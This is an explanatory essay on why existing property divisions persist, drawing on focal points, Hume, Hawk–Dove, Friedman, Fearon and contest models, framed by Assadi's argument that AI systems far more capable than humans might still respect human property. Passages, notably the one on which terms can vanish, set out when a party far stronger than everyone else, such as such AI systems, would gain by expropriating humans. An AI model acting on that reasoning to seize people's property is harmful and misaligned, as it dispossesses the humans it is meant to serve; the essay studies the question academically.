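# Why existing property divisions persist: focal points, the cost of renegotiation, and when the protection fails

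## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

People who could grow richer by taking a weaker group's property often leave it alone. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers one explanation. The existing allocation (who owns what now, whether or not it came about justly) is the one everyone expects others to respect, and people who violate it by taking one owner's property weaken the expectation that protects their own. Economists have used this idea to explain how property can exist where no police or courts enforce it. A few writers have also applied it to whether humans could keep their property in an economy run by far more capable machines.

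Guive Assadi's main example in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last edited in January 2026, is Alaska. He estimates the state's wealth at roughly $1 trillion, excluding federal property, and asks why the rest of America doesn't take it. The law forbids it, but the other forty-nine states could change the law (ratifying a constitutional amendment takes only thirty-eight) and withdraw every right Alaskans have. They would also win a civil war if there were one. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans and that this partly explains their restraint, but he thinks the bigger reason is that a total expropriation would wreck trust in property everywhere else.

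In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Assadi describes two kinds of damage from expropriation. Every remaining owner would think "I might be next". There would also be less to buy, because people who expect to lose what they build stop putting effort into it. For example, a restaurant owner who sees a real chance of losing the place tomorrow might not bother to clean the floors.

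### Equilibrium and focal point

Expropriation here means taking property without the owner's consent and without full compensation, and a seizure is an act of expropriation. If a government forces a farmer to sell a field for a new road but pays him its full value, that is not expropriation in this sense.

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no party gains by departing alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses an "ownership game" to show how property can be an equilibrium. Two people stand near an asset worth 99, and each independently decides whether to claim it or defer. A lone claimant gets the 99. If both claim, they fight and each ends up with −1. If both defer, each gets 0. If everyone expects the first player to claim, the second does best to defer, since claiming would turn 0 into −1, and the first does best to claim. Myerson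 interprets this equilibrium as the first player owning the asset. The equilibrium in which the second player owns it is equally stable. In a third equilibrium, each player claims with probability 99%, so they fight about 98% of the time and each gets zero on average. Myerson likens this one to a society with ill-defined property rights.

The payoffs alone do not determine which of these outcomes the players will reach, but a focal point can. A focal point, also called a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an outcome that people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to expect it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reported that people trying to match a stranger's choice do far better than chance when one option stands out. In a quarrel over who owns something, the option that stands out is usually leaving it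 with the person who already has it.

This does not yet explain Alaska, for two reasons. Myerson's second player defers because he would lose more in a fight than he could gain, whereas the other forty-nine states would win a fight with Alaska. And an equilibrium only rules out gains from departing *alone*. Oregon would gain nothing by sending its own troops to Anchorage, but a constitutional amendment is a joint departure, which the definition doesn't cover. We still need to explain why the forty-nine states do not organise.

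### The premises

Spelled out, Assadi's explanation has five premises:

1. There are several parties, and each has to reckon with what the others will do.
2. Each party has holdings of its own that it wants to keep.
3. Each party reads a seizure as news about its own safety. After watching one owner lose everything, it thinks its own loss more likely than before.
4. No other rule of ownership is as easy to agree on as the existing allocation.
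5. What each party expects to lose through the seizure is worth more than its share of the loot.

If all five conditions hold, each party would rather leave the weaker owner alone and can predict that the others would too. The weaker owner doesn't need to be strong, popular or useful for this to work.

The premise about news is the most open to attack. Filan told Assadi that he is "sort of in the position of an Alaskan", and that the argument relies heavily on this symmetry. A resident of Ohio has little reason to think that a majority willing to strip Alaska would spare Ohio. But if the victims have a trait that onlookers lack and never expect to acquire, the onlookers might learn nothing about their own prospects. The argument has much less force against a confined seizure, meaning one that others believe will stop at one group or one occasion. Assadi answers that onlookers can acquire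 the trait later. If a society lets people lose their property once they stop producing anything, everyone who plans to retire has a reason to worry.

The premise about rival rules holds even though some rival rules are perfectly clear. "Every state keeps its property except Alaska" is clear, but so is "every state except Alaska and Wyoming," and forty-eight states could profit from that second rule by the same reasoning. Once the parties have dropped the existing allocation, there is no obvious place to stop. Schelling made this point by asking "If not R, what then?" about a guessing game in which one player had already proposed the letter R.

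The last premise is that the parties would lose more than they gain by moving to another focal point. Assadi himself says that his argument works only if this is true. Because the premise compares two quantities, it helps to write it as an inequality.

### The seizure condition

Joining a seizure pays a party if

sV − c > qH + D

where V is the value of the target's property, s is the party's share of it, and c is what the party spends on taking it. On the other side, H is the party's own holdings. The spillover risk, q, is the rise in the chance of losing those holdings that follows from taking someone else's. D is the party's loss from reduced investment and trade. Neither Assadi nor the earlier writers use this formula, which is only a summary of the argument made for this text.

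The condition makes three important simplifications. It treats any later loss as total. It weighs a dollar of expected loss the same as a dollar of certain gain, though most people fear a small chance of ruin more than that, which would make them more reluctant to join. It also assumes that the party's decision affects whether the seizure happens. If the seizure will go ahead anyway, the party suffers qH + D whether it joins or not, and joining is worthwhile whenever sV is more than c. So the condition fits a party whose consent the others need, or a coalition deciding as one body. For example, thirteen states must refuse to ratify a constitutional amendment to block it, so one state's refusal is not enough on its own.

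If the other forty-nine states act as a single party and keep everything they seize from Alaska, s is 1 and sV is $1 trillion. Setting c and D to zero makes the case for seizure as strong as possible. According to the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026), the net worth of American households and nonprofit organisations was $195.9 trillion at the end of June 2026. Subtracting Alaska's $1 trillion leaves H at about $194.9 trillion. The two sides are equal when q is 1 ÷ 194.9, or about 0.51%. If seizing Alaska raised other Americans' chance of losing everything by more than about one in 195, their expected loss would exceed their gain.

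(The ratio is rough. The Federal Reserve's figure covers only households and nonprofits, while Assadi's figure for Alaska leaves out only federal property.)

Half a percent is the total added risk over the whole future, so the yearly equivalent is much smaller. For someone who discounts future income at 5% a year, a permanent extra risk of about 0.026% a year, or one in 3,900, does the same damage. This threshold is low, but the arithmetic does not establish that the real spillover risk reaches it, and the risk could be lower still if Americans regarded Alaska as a special case.

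Treating forty-nine states as one party also hides differences in wealth among their residents. Split equally among some 340 million people, the loot comes to about $2,900 each. With c and D still at zero, someone with $1 million breaks even at a q of 0.29%. Someone whose entire wealth is $2,900 breaks even only if the seizure makes it certain that he will lose it all, and anyone poorer gains at any q. Even in the example that best suits the argument, the restraint comes from people with wealth to lose.

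### Other reasons to leave Alaska alone

Affection for the owners is an obvious possible reason not to seize their property, but the seizure condition has no term for it. Assadi does not think that respect for property rests on innate feeling. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers, among whom a skilled hunter must hand over his kill to the group or risk ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder. People with the same instincts as modern Americans have evidently lived under very different rules of ownership. This is evidence against an innate respect for property, but it doesn't show how much sympathy for Alaskans in particular protects them.

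The victim's power to fight back is part of c. Filan pointed out in the interview that Alaskans own a lot of guns, so an invader would suffer some losses even though the invasion would succeed. Assadi agreed that insurgencies often inflict losses on a stronger side, but called this a complicated and somewhat separate topic. His own argument is meant to hold even when the victim can do no damage.

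The victim may also be worth more as a trading partner than as a source of loot. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this reason to argue for peace between humans and AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, because in each bargain both sides give up something they value less than what they get. In their game-theoretic model, a long run of such bargains is worth more to either side than destroying the other. They acknowledge that this assumes humans will have something valuable to offer, and they expect humans to have it for longer than many people think. Even an AI that was better than humans at every task might find its own time too valuable to spend on the less valuable tasks. Assadi's argument doesn't need this assumption. He argues that expropriating humans would be a mistake even if they were pure rentiers,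 people who live on income from property and contribute no labour. Lost trade with the victim is part of D in the seizure condition, but Assadi claims that qH, and the part of D that comes from everyone else investing less, remain when the victim has nothing to sell.

Alaska is therefore better as an illustration than as evidence. Americans like Alaskans, Alaskans would shoot back, and Alaska sells oil. Because all of these reasons not to seize the state operate at once, we can't tell how much the fear of being next contributes. A test needs cases in which the other reasons are weak or absent.

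### Which terms can vanish

Three situations look likely to defeat the argument, and each of them empties a different part of the condition.

A party far stronger than all the rest has a q close to zero. Whatever the others learn from the seizure, they can't act on it, because nobody can take the strong party's holdings. The only remaining restraint is D, the loss it suffers when frightened people invest and trade less. If it can produce everything it wants by itself, D disappears too.

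A cheap, well-coordinated seizure has almost no c. If it also happens only once, and onlookers believe it won't be repeated, then q is low and most of D disappears. With the Alaska figures, an added risk of one in a thousand means an expected loss of about $195 billion, against $1 trillion of loot. This result depends on what onlookers believe, and a coalition that organises one cheap seizure gives them evidence that it could organise another.

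If a group owns nothing, H is zero, so qH is zero for any q. The group still bears the cost of the seizure itself, and it may lose wages in the disorder that follows. But if its members earn little or nothing, the prospect of economic ruin gives them little reason to hold back.

### Where the argument comes from

Most parts of the argument are old. David Hume described stable possession as a convention in 1740, Schelling supplied the idea of the focal point, and David Friedman (1994), in *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, observed that a bargainer who gives up such a point "has no idea where he will end up". The economist Robin Hanson applied a related idea to AI in "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want one that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence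 in check, and would hardly look for one full of short, stupid and sickly people. Retirees would care less about whether the country valued their skills and just as much about the rest. Hanson thought that living among robots vastly more capable than people would be like that retirement, because humans would have little to offer and would mostly need the robots to be law-abiding enough to respect human property. This depended on the robots using the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans, but he did not explain what would stop them from keeping the law for themselves and excluding humans. Assadi, who cites the post, offers spillover risk as the explanation.

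## Why would rivals settle on the existing division rather than a new one?

The payoffs in Myerson's ownership game don't determine which player becomes the owner. Schelling gave puzzles to what he called an "unscientific sample" of people to see what can settle such questions.

Thomas Schelling asked 42 people to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same side, and 36 said heads. When he told people to meet a stranger in New York without giving a place or a time, more than half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon. Many of them were students, as he recalled in an interview with Region Focus (2005), and he was teaching at Yale, a train ride from Grand Central, so people from elsewhere might have picked another landmark. People can also coordinate more easily on an option that is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads,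 the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who went to a crossroads all chose different ones.

Those players only wanted to match, but rivals also care which option they match on. One of Schelling's puzzles for rivals is close to a dispute over property. Two players each get a sheet of paper, one marked with an X and the other blank. The holder of the X can leave it or erase it, and the other player can leave his sheet blank or write an X. If exactly one sheet ends up with an X, its holder gets $3 and the other player gets $2. Otherwise both get nothing. Eighteen of the 22 people who started with the X left it alone, and 14 of the 19 who started with a blank sheet left it blank, although the X was worth more. Against those opponents, leaving the sheet blank earned $1.64 on average, compared with $0.55 for writing an X. Schelling thought players kept the original arrangement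 because the status quo is more obvious than change.

Equal division is a strong competitor to the status quo, though, because it is simple and unique too. Schelling had pairs of people each claim a share of $100, on condition that the two claims added up to no more than $100, and 36 out of 40 people claimed $50. Anyone who wants to replace the existing allocation can therefore propose an equal split. But equal division is harder to apply outside an experiment like this, because people must first agree on who gets a share and what a house or a patent is worth.

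The way a problem is described also affects which division people choose. Schelling asked people to split a $25 tax bill, without talking to each other, between someone with an income of $100 and someone with an income of $150. Twelve of 16 split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people split it equally instead. By the same logic, calling a region's oil "the nation's resources" makes equal shares easier to think of, while calling it "Alaska's oil" brings the existing division to mind more easily.

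### Hume on possession

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that possessions are as useful to a thief as to their owner, and that there are too few to satisfy everyone. Nobody, by contrast, can take your peace of mind or gain by injuring your body. Each person therefore benefits from leaving others with what they have, provided they do the same for him. Hume thought this required no promise. Two men rowing a boat pull together without one, because each stroke is worth making only if the other man makes his. The convention grows slowly as people suffer from breaches of it and come to expect restraint from one another. In a large nation, Hume added, people find it harder to see how a single breach leads to disorder, and may give in to a more immediate interest.

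A convention of leaving people in possession still needs a way to tell who possesses what. Hume, in *Of the rules, which determine property*, rejected giving each thing to the person it suits best, because one thing may suit several people and everyone judges such questions in his own favour. He thought strangers founding a new society would quickly agree that each should keep what he already had.

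Hume gave two reasons why people settle on the existing division. First, they grow attached to what they have, and mind losing it more than going without something they never owned. Second, when two things are already connected, people tend to imagine a further connection between them. A man holding a tool already has a connection with it, and ownership is a similar connection, so people easily come to think of the tool as his. Hume's example is a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelling over a bottle of Rhenish wine, a bottle of Burgundy and a bottle of port. An umpire who wanted to look impartial would give each man the wine of his own country.

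Hume limited the rule of present possession to the founding of a society. Afterwards it would reward every thief who got away with the goods. Four other rules then take over, and he explained each partly by its hold on the imagination:

- *Occupation* gives a thing without an owner to the first person to possess it, because first possession attracts the most attention.
- *Prescription* gives a thing to whoever has had it for a long time, when nobody can establish how it was first acquired.
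- *Accession* gives an owner whatever is closely connected with his property and less important than it, such as the fruit of his garden. Britain's ownership of the Orkneys seems natural, while nobody would think that owning the Orkneys gave a claim to Britain.
- *Succession* gives a dead person's goods to his children, who come to mind first when people ask who should have them.

The existing division depends on whom people recognise as the owner, who may not be the person holding the goods. A stolen car, for example, still belongs to the person it was stolen from.

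These rules sometimes give no answer. Hume retold an old story about two Greek colonies that each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner threw his spear into the gate before the other arrived. Hume thought nobody could decide which colony owned the city, because the imagination has no exact standard for such a case. An existing allocation can't serve as a focal point when it is unclear who owns what.

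In *Of the transference of property by consent*, Hume also admitted that the rules depend largely on chance, so people often end up with goods that don't suit them. His remedy was to let owners transfer their property by agreement. If a field is worth more to a neighbour than to its owner, the neighbour can buy it, and nobody has to reopen the whole division. This doesn't help someone who wants the field but has nothing to offer for it.

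Schlicht (1995) argues in *Hume's Counterpoint* that usefulness alone cannot explain why people keep to such general rules. Any rule can be amended to allow exceptions where breaking it would do more good. His example is "never tell a lie" against "never tell a lie if it can be detected, otherwise select the best alternative". The second is better on results alone, so Schlicht concludes that people must prefer clear rules as such. The same reasoning applies to "respect everyone's property, except where taking it pays". If Schlicht is right, other people's distaste for exceptions partly protects a weak owner, but they might not much mind an exception that is clear enough.

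### Why some rule holds, and why it need not be possession

In the 1970s the British biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues used a game called Hawk–Dove to study how animals contest food, mates and territory. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A "hawk" fights and a "dove" yields. Two hawks fight until one is injured. The winner gets V and the injured animal loses C. Each has an even chance of winning, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves get V/2 each.

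Let V be 2 and C be 4. Two hawks then get −1 each, two doves get 1 each, and a hawk meeting a dove gets 2 and leaves the dove with 0. Fighting is better when everyone else yields, but yielding is better when everyone else fights. The population settles where half of all opponents play hawk, because hawks then average 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 and doves average the same, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

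Now suppose that one animal in each encounter got there first, and that each animal is the owner half the time and the intruder half the time. Maynard Smith gave the name "bourgeois" to the rule of fighting as an owner and yielding as an intruder. When everyone follows it, nobody fights. Each animal gets 2 as an owner and 0 as an intruder, an average of 1, which is twice what the mixed population earns. A newcomer with any other rule does worse:

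| Newcomer's rule in a bourgeois population | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight as owner, yield as intruder | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always fight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Always yield | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yield as owner, fight as intruder | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The bourgeois rule is stable here only because the harm from losing a fight (C) exceeds the value of the prize (V). If V were 6 and C still 4, an intruder would get 1 on average by fighting instead of 0 by retreating, so intruders would challenge owners every time. Both animals are also equally good fighters in this model.

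The opposite rule, under which the intruder is ready to fight and the owner yields, is just as stable. If everyone follows it, nobody fights and everyone again earns 1 on average. An owner that defended its territory would have to fight, because intruders would not back down. Hawk–Dove therefore explains why a population would settle on some rule that avoids fights, but not why the rule should favour the owner.

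Under the opposite rule, where owners give way to intruders, an intruder who takes something must give it up to the next intruder. This hardly matters with a meal, since the winner eats it. But nobody would keep a field long enough to harvest anything, so a society that followed this rule would be poor. Even so, anyone in that society who was the only one to defend his field would be worse off for doing so.

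In *The Economics of Rights, Cooperation and Welfare* (1986), the economist Robert Sugden argued that people can follow a rule only if they notice the difference it depends on. Possession is easy to notice, which helps a rule based on it gain followers early, and the rule with more followers has an advantage. In the example above, suppose a fraction x of the population follows the bourgeois rule and the rest follow the opposite one. Two followers of the same rule earn 1 each on average, and followers of different rules earn 0, so those who follow the bourgeois rule earn x on average and the others earn 1 − x. The bourgeois rule therefore takes over if x is even slightly above one half. Sugden also argued that people extend rules by analogy, so someone who has learned to respect possession in one kind of dispute does the same in another.

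This explains a great deal if possession stands out before any convention exists, but less if it stands out because people have grown up with property. Sugden later wrote with Isoni and Zheng, in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020), that it is unclear whether focal points produce conventions or conventions produce focal points. The order may not matter much for a society that already has property, because its members expect each other to respect possession either way. It matters more for parties with no shared history of ownership.

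### Defending a boundary

In *A Positive Account of Property Rights*, David Friedman considers two neighbors who live without police or courts. Each can steal from the other or injure him, at some loss to himself. Both would gain by agreeing on who owns what, but they could agree on many different divisions, and each threatens to refuse any he dislikes. Neither believes the other's threats, because someone who was bluffing would make the same ones. Talking therefore doesn't reveal their real limits, which leaves them in much the same position as Schelling's players, who could not talk at all. If the two are about equally strong and a stream runs between their farms, Friedman expects them to settle on the stream as the boundary.

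Suppose the slightly stronger farmer then demands a tribute of one sack of grain a year. The other farmer would lose less by handing it over than by fighting. But once he gives one sack, he has no obvious reason to refuse two or ten, because "no tribute" was the only limit both men could recognise. He therefore has good reason to fight over a single sack, and because his neighbour can see this, his threat to fight is believable. Schelling had made the same point about bargaining. Someone who lowers his demand from 60% to 50% can hold firm there, but if he drops to 49%, his opponent will expect him to keep conceding.

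A contract can still move the boundary, because agreeing on it creates a new focal point. In Friedman's example, you own an orchard and I own an axe. You offer me a bushel of apples to cut down a tree that shades the orchard, I cut it down, and you refuse to pay. I am no stronger than I was before the deal, but you now have more reason to believe me if I threaten to cut down your orchard. Demanding apples before the deal would have been extortion, an attempt to move you from the division we had agreed on. Now I am trying to restore an agreement that we both know you made, and you have less reason to resist.

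Economists would usually say that people enforce their contracts to gain a reputation for doing so. Friedman agrees but thinks this explanation is incomplete, because someone might equally well want a reputation for carrying out extortion. In pure logic, "fight every second time" is also as consistent a policy as "always fight". People recognise only "always fight" as a policy because of how they classify actions. Friedman therefore also expects violent conflict where cultures meet, since people who classify actions differently will not see the same boundaries.

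It is harder to explain why anyone would carry out a threat when giving in would leave him better off. Friedman first answers that giving in invites further demands, though an aggressor might be able to keep the surrender secret and limit himself to one demand. He therefore adds an argument from the economist Robert Frank. If others know that you will not back down, they have no reason to make the demand, and people are too bad at lying for a coward to pass as stubborn. So it may be best to actually be stubborn, even though that sometimes means fighting at a loss. Friedman's example is the Falklands War of 1982. Britain sacrificed far more than the islands were worth, which he finds hard to explain unless the British felt they were defending their property.

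In both Friedman's story and Hawk–Dove, an owner's willingness to fight protects him. Hume likewise thought the convention would not protect creatures too weak to resist. Assadi's argument has to work even for owners who would certainly lose a fight. It can use Friedman's point that a small breach leaves no obvious place to stop, but only if someone other than the victim cares about that.

Friedman's account gives some reason to doubt that rivals will settle on the existing division. He expects norms to develop between pairs of people who gain by them, whether or not everyone else joins in. Nineteenth-century whalers had a workable rule for whales that one ship harpooned and another brought in. They had no rule to limit the total catch, which would have helped only if nearly everyone had obeyed it, and they hunted one species after another almost to extinction. Protecting a stranger's property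 to maintain general confidence seems closer to limiting the catch, because it also helps only if nearly everyone does it.

### What happens when one side wants another outcome

In *Focal points in pure coordination games*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested Schelling's idea in the laboratory. Later experiments have repeatedly found that people match well when all the possible matches pay the same, but that rivals match less well.

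In a 1992 experiment the same three researchers dealt each of two players four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10 and any other combination was worthless, so the players usually had to pool their cards. Each then named a share, and they had a deal if the two shares came to no more than £10. Players could have treated holding more aces as a claim to more of the money. According to Isoni and colleagues, 95% of players with two aces asked for £5, but so did 52% of those with three. Another 24% of those with three asked for £6, and only 12% asked for the proportional share of £7.50. Existing holdings thus had some influence, but less than equal division did. The aces were a weak form of property, though, since the players had only just received them, by luck, and could not use them alone.

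Even tiny differences in payoff can disrupt a focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked pairs of players to choose between options labelled X and Y. When a match on either option paid both players $5, 76% chose X, which gives two random players a 64% chance of matching. In other versions, one player got more from matching on X and the other from matching on Y. When the larger prize was $5.10 and the smaller $5, only 52% chose X and the chance of a match fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. When the larger prize was $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more, and the chance of a match was 47%.

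Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes made people more likely to choose the obvious option when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

X and Y have nothing to do with ownership, and a more natural setting gives focal points a better chance. In 2013 Isoni and three co-authors gave pairs of players a board with a "base" for each player and several discs worth money. Each player secretly marked the discs he claimed. If both claimed the same disc, they got nothing, and otherwise each kept what he had claimed. In one layout each base had a disc near it, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In a neutral layout neither disc was closer to either player. Isoni and colleagues report how much of the available money the players could expect to collect:

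| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Neutral layout | Gain from closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 points |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 points |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 points |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 points |

Closeness helped less as the values of the two discs became more unequal. With values of 10 and 1, its effect was no longer statistically significant.

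A later experiment suggests that envy of the player who gets more is not the main cause of this. In 2020 Isoni, Sugden and Zheng tested a game in which the same player got the larger payoff wherever the two matched, so the other had no better outcome to hold out for. Pairs agreed more often in this game than when each player favoured a different outcome, even when the payoffs were 17 and 4. People will apparently accept a bad share if no other division would improve it. A very unequal existing allocation can therefore persist, but it is in more danger when its losers can see another division that would make them much better off.

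Leaving people unsure what they stand to gain does not help either. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information* (2019), Isoni and three co-authors hid some or all of the discs' values, so players did not know whether their interests conflicted. These players claimed the nearer disc less often than players in comparable games who knew the values.

An experiment that Russell Cooper and three colleagues published in 1993 gives more support to the idea that rivals defer to whoever came first. Two players each preferred a different outcome, which gave 600 points to the player who preferred it and 200 to the other. When they chose at the same time, they reached one particular player's preferred outcome in 19% of games. When that player chose first, but the other could not see the choice, they reached it in 62%. In standard game theory, moving first gives no strategic advantage if the other player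 can't see the move, so the players seem to have treated coming first as a reason to expect that player to get her way.

Isoni and colleagues think that labels on the players may work better than labels on the options, perhaps because they show directly who should get more. "Owner" and "intruder" are labels on players, as "the one with the X" was in Schelling's puzzle. Cooper's result is therefore a better guide to property than the X and Y game, but still only a rough one, because the player who moved first did not own anything.

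The parties to a real seizure can also talk to each other, which most of these players could not. In 2014 Isoni and his co-authors let pairs bargain over the discs for 90 seconds while each could see the other's claims. The players tried first to leave little of the money unclaimed, then to keep the shares as equal as possible. Closeness mattered mainly when several divisions did equally well on both counts. Schelling had expected such cues to keep much of their influence in open bargaining, but they had only a minor effect in this experiment.

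The pull of the existing allocation therefore weakens as the potential gain from a seizure, sV in the seizure condition, grows. People may leave a neighbour's field alone out of habit when it is worth little to them. That habit is much less reliable when forty-nine states could share $1 trillion, so most of the restraint would have to come from what they expected to lose. The experiments did not test the effect of such losses, because players who failed to agree won no prize but kept everything they had owned before the game.

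## What does it cost to reopen a settled division?

People who reopen the question of who owns houses, land and companies have much more to lose than the players in those experiments. They may use up part of the property fighting over it, fail to agree on a new division, or agree on one that the next vote overturns. Meanwhile, they have less reason to work and invest. In the seizure condition, fighting and failed bargains raise c, repeated votes raise q, and lost work and investment make up D.

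### Effort spent on the contest

Rivals for a piece of property might hire soldiers, lawyers or lobbyists, and the losers don't get their money back. Economists call this a contest. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys the best-known model, Gordon Tullock's, and its many variants. In the simplest version, n identical rivals decide at the same time how much to spend. Each one's chance of winning equals her share of the total spending. The prize is worth V to each of them, however much they spend, and they care only about their average gain.

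Suppose one rival spends g and the others together spend S to win a prize worth V. Her expected gain is gV/(g + S) − g. An extra dollar raises her expected winnings by SV/(g + S)², so she stops spending when that equals 1. Because the n rivals are identical, S = (n − 1)g, so g = (n − 1)V/n². Together, they therefore spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value.

If the prize is $100, two rivals spend $25 each, or half the prize in total. Ten rivals spend $9 each, or 90% of the prize in total. Each of the ten spends $9 for a one-in-ten chance of winning $100, so she gains $1 on average. An equal split without a contest would have given her $10.

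These figures depend on how strongly spending affects the outcome. In a more general version of the model, rivals spend half as much when the outcome responds half as strongly, and nothing when it is pure luck. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) showed that in no equilibrium of the game do rivals spend more than the prize is worth, even when the outcome responds very strongly, contrary to what some early writers suspected. People in laboratories routinely spend more than the model predicts, but the economist Dickson points out that they play for small prizes. Dickson expects rivals to spend less than the simple model implies when the prize is large, because an extra dollar then matters less to the winner.

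Unequal rivals also waste less. If each dollar that A spends counts for as much as nine of B's, then by the same calculation each spends 9% of the prize, or 18% in total, and A wins 90% of the time. A strong party can therefore take a weak owner's property quite cheaply. The winners waste more afterwards if they compete with each other for the loot. If 49 equal states fought over Alaska's $1 trillion on Tullock's terms, they would spend 48/49 of it, or about $980 billion.

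### Bargains that fail

The states could avoid most of that waste by agreeing on their shares beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) tries to explain why rivals sometimes fail to do this. In his example, two sides can either agree on how to divide $100 or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each side $20, and each has an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth $30 on average to each. Both sides are better off with any split that gives each more than $30. Fighting wastes money whoever wins, so there is normally some bargain that both would prefer. An expected gain from fighting is therefore not enough to explain why a side fought instead of bargaining.

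Fearon thinks rational rivals have two main reasons for missing such a bargain. One is private information. If each side is certain it would win, each thinks a fight is worth $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Rational people with the same facts should reach the same estimate, so one side must know something the other doesn't, such as how good its army is or how long its people would put up with a war. It could tell the other side, but it would get a better deal by exaggerating, so the other side has little reason to believe it.

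The other reason is a commitment problem, which arises when a party has reason to make a promise now but can't bind itself to keep it later. Fearon uses this to explain why a declining power might attack a rising one. Suppose A and B must divide $100 a year for ten years. A war costs each side $20, and the winner keeps the money for all remaining years. They are evenly matched now, but from next year A would be certain to win. An equal split every year would give each of them $500. Fighting now would give each of them $480 on average (half of $1,000, minus $20), so both would prefer the equal split.

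But next year A could fight for the remaining $900 at a cost of $20, so it would accept no less than $880. If B waits, it can get at most $100 this year and $20 over the next nine years. B attacks now because A can't credibly promise to keep sharing equally.

Fearon is less convinced by a further explanation, that some things can't be divided. Rivals can usually compensate each other with money, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

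An existing allocation saves people from most of these difficulties. You can know which house is your neighbour's without knowing how well he can fight. If ownership depended on strength, you would have to find out, and he would have a reason to mislead you. A coalition that seized Alaska would also have a commitment problem, since its members could not credibly promise to spare Wyoming.

### Votes that settle nothing

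Even when people divide property by peaceful vote, they are still tempted to take one more owner's share. Suppose three people divide 100 by majority vote, and anyone can propose a new division at any time. They start with (50, 50, 0). The third person proposes (60, 0, 40), which passes because he and the first person both gain. The second person, who now has nothing, proposes (0, 50, 50), and the third votes for it because 50 is more than 40. Then the first person proposes (40, 60, 0), which the second prefers because 60 is more than 50.

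Equal shares don't end the process either, since two people with 33⅓ each would both gain from (50, 50, 0). No division can be final, because someone always has a share that the other two can vote to take and split between them.

A stricter majority doesn't solve the problem. If fifty states needed forty-nine votes to change the division, any forty-nine could still strip the fiftieth of its share. Only a unanimity rule would stop them, because the victim would vote against the change.

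People could outvote the existing allocation as easily as any other, but it lasts because they rarely treat ownership as something to vote on. Suppose the first person has 50 a year and joins a vote that raises it to 60. If the voting then continues every year, and each person is equally likely to be left out, he will average 33⅓. He gains 10 once and then loses an average of nearly 17 every year after. The vote is worthwhile for him only if he expects it to be the last one, or close to it.

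This arithmetic shows that some majority could always gain from a new division, but not that such a majority will form. Legislatures have rules about who can make proposals, and passing a law takes time, so a division might last for years. Some game theorists have built models in which owners who foresee the cycle protect one another.

### Lost work and investment

The risk of losing property can change what people do even if nobody takes it. Suppose a farmer needs $80 worth of seed and labour to grow a crop worth $100. If he sees a 10% chance that someone will take the crop, it is worth $90 to him on average, and he still plants it. If he sees a 25% chance, it is worth only $75, so he leaves the field empty, even though there was a 75% chance that nobody would have taken the crop.

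The loss therefore depends on how profitable the work was. If the same crop cost only $20 to grow, the farmer would keep planting until the risk reached 80%. People with thin margins or many years to wait for a return give up first. Existing assets, such as a field or an oil well, remain when their owners lose confidence, but the owners may stop maintaining them.

Insecure ownership also makes everyday life harder. If nobody owned houses, Assadi told AXRP, he would have to go from door to door every day to find an empty one. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*, the economist James Buchanan argues that someone whose title to land is in doubt can't predict what rival claimants or the courts will do. The land is worth less to him, and he will have trouble selling it to someone who could use it better.

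### How much protection the cost buys

In the book, Buchanan asks when people will go on respecting a division of property they never agreed to. In another chapter, *Constitutional Contract*, he imagines people living without law. Each divides his effort among producing goods, guarding them and stealing from others. The result, which he calls the "natural distribution", is stable but wasteful, and everyone could gain by agreeing to steal and guard less. Their children inherit the agreement without having made it. Buchanan thinks the children are more likely to respect it if they have roughly what they could expect from a new settlement.

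In Buchanan's example, A would have 10 units without law and B would have 2. Peace adds 5 to each, so they end up with 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that without law they would now have 6 each. B's 7 is still better than that, but if peace again added 5 to each side, a new settlement would give B 11. Buchanan suggests that A might willingly accept a division of 13 and 9 because it would be more secure.

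Fearon uses a simpler test, which compares each person's holding only with what they would get by fighting. Suppose A and B have 100 between them and a fight would destroy 20. If A would win 60% of what was left, she would get 48 and B would get 32. Neither can gain by fighting as long as A has at least 48 and B has at least 32, so any division that gives A between 48 and 68 survives.

If A would instead win 90% of what was left, she would get 72 and B would get 8, so the surviving divisions give A between 72 and 92. An equal split, which was safe before, is now well outside that range. It would survive only if the fight destroyed more than 44% of the property, because A's 90% of the remainder would then be no more than about 50.

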